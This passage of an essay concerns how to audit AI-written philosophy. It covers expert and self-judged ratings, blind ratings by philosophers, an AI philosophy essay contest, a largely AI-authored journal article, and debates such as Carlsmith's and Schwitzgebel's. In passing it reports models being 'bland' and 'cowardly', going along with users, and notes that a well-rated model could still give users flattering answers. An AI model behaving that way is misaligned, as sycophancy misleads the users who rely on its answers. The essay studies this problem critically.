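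A reader new to the subject will probably find this a strong reply. A specialist may score it lower because they know the standard objections to person-affecting views, including some very counterintuitive consequences. The raters tried to balance these two readings but didn't always agree on how. The instructions for an audit should specify in advance how to weigh them. If the aim is to find what only a specialist can see, reviewers should judge the critique with the literature in mind and write down which part of the literature changed their score.

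Agreement between a model's own verdicts is even weaker evidence. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small Gemma model wrote eight answers to each moral question and then judged all 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie, and the model's overall preferences were the reward in its training. According to the paper's title, this made the model "decisive but pliable". Judging both orders removes one source of inconsistency, but a judge can still prefer the same bad argument both times.

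### What philosophers think of AI answers when they don't know the source

If experts' ratings are used in place of an answer key, it matters whether the experts' opinion of AI affects how they rate. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a study by Yibo Meng, Bingyi Liu and colleagues that interviewed 16 philosophy scholars every year from 2023 to 2025. Ding (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the participants as scholars and students. They first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally questioned on principle whether it could think philosophically at all, with arguments about understanding, having a body, and taking responsibility for what one says.

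As the experts increasingly recognised the systems' formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered real philosophy. They became more critical, but not because the answers were bad. In blind ratings of human and AI answers, they credited the AI answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

Meng and colleagues call this a failure to update fixed beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg suggests it may be partly stubbornness and partly a useful rethinking of what philosophy is. There may also be no conflict, since someone can find an answer original and still believe that the system that produced it understands nothing.

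The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But what reviewers said about AI in general poorly predicted how they rated its answers, which gives auditors another reason to hide where answers come from. High ratings for originality don't show that the answers were sound.

Philosophers' complaints have also changed. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, none of whom thought that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They called the models "bland" and "cowardly" because they stayed neutral and went along with whatever the user wanted. Those who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview, so the findings are mainly of historical interest. The complaint still matters to auditors because an answer that never takes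 a position contains few errors that a reviewer can mark, so an audit that only counts errors will score it well.

### A contest and an experiment in publishing

Philosophers have begun to judge longer AI-written work as well. In September 2026, Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, reported on the AI Philosophy Competition, a contest for essays that are mainly AI-generated. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

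The contest should show how good AI-written philosophy can be when people guide the model and choose the best result. Nobody will see the discarded drafts, so the contest won't measure how often models go wrong. The judges also know that every essay is largely the work of AI, and they have no human essays for comparison. The reports on methods may be more useful to an auditor than the ranking, because they could show how much correction a good essay needed.

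The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written, though it has since decided to prohibit AI-authored content. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein says he "worked with Claude the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. The article therefore shows what a specialist and a model can do together, but it is poor evidence about the errors that would have remained without him.

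### The case for AI philosophy and the case against

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will have to do philosophy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The argument starts from how philosophers study a concept such as knowledge. They propose a general account, test it on unusual cases, and revise the account or their intuitions until the two fit. AI systems will face many situations unlike those in their training, and will have to decide how human concepts apply there. Carlsmith wants them to do so in ways that people would endorse after reflection.

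That takes both the ability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to use it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually and worries more about the disposition. The expert ratings test only one part of the ability, which is whether a model can recognise a good objection when asked. A model could score perfectly and still give a user the flattering answer in ordinary conversation. Carlsmith also thinks that philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be unusually hard to evaluate, and that good human-like philosophy may be partly specific to humans. If so, the ratings of six like-minded people are a narrow basis for training a model, even if the six agree closely.

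Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, is optimistic for a more practical reason. AI systems can put published theories into symbols and search for counterexamples on a scale no philosopher could manage. He expects this to work best in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a program can check some of the results. He concedes that models tend to dwell on minor technical points and that there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem.

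Some philosophers object to AI-written work even if the arguments are good. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out Eric Schwitzgebel's reason, which is that readers have limited time and can't check everything. If an expert chose the words, that is some evidence that the text deserves attention and that the details are right. He thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions for this reason, though he agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it.

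His argument is about choosing what to read, so it matters little in an audit, where specialists are paid to read every answer closely. It matters a great deal to ordinary users, who have to decide how far to trust an answer they can't check. In the comments, Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of quality that knowing the authorship hardly adds to it. His reply holds only if referees catch the errors, and the trials with planted errors in medical papers give some reason to doubt that they do. Eli Alshanetsky worried that nobody can verify human authorship, so a ban would rest on trust and on editors' guesses.

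The question is already practical. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detection software and its settings.

Other critics reject the idea that only the result counts. Kaufman (2026) objects to colleagues who treat philosophy as a way of accumulating important truths, so that it doesn't matter how anyone arrives at them. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that judging the output alone isn't enough, because people disagree about what ethical inquiry is and what it demands of the inquirer. A contributor to Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) takes the opposite view and compares a philosophy paper to a mathematical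 proof, which is valuable for the understanding it gives its readers, whoever wrote it.

An auditor doesn't have to take sides on what philosophy is for. Either way, someone who asks a chatbot about Frankfurt's cases is worse off if the answer presents a disputed premise as settled. But if Kaufman and Loi are right, a model whose arguments earn top ratings could still fall short as a philosopher, and rating its texts would not detect this. Loi proposes that researchers be open about how they used AI. An auditor who keeps the prompts, drafts and human corrections can do this with almost no extra work.
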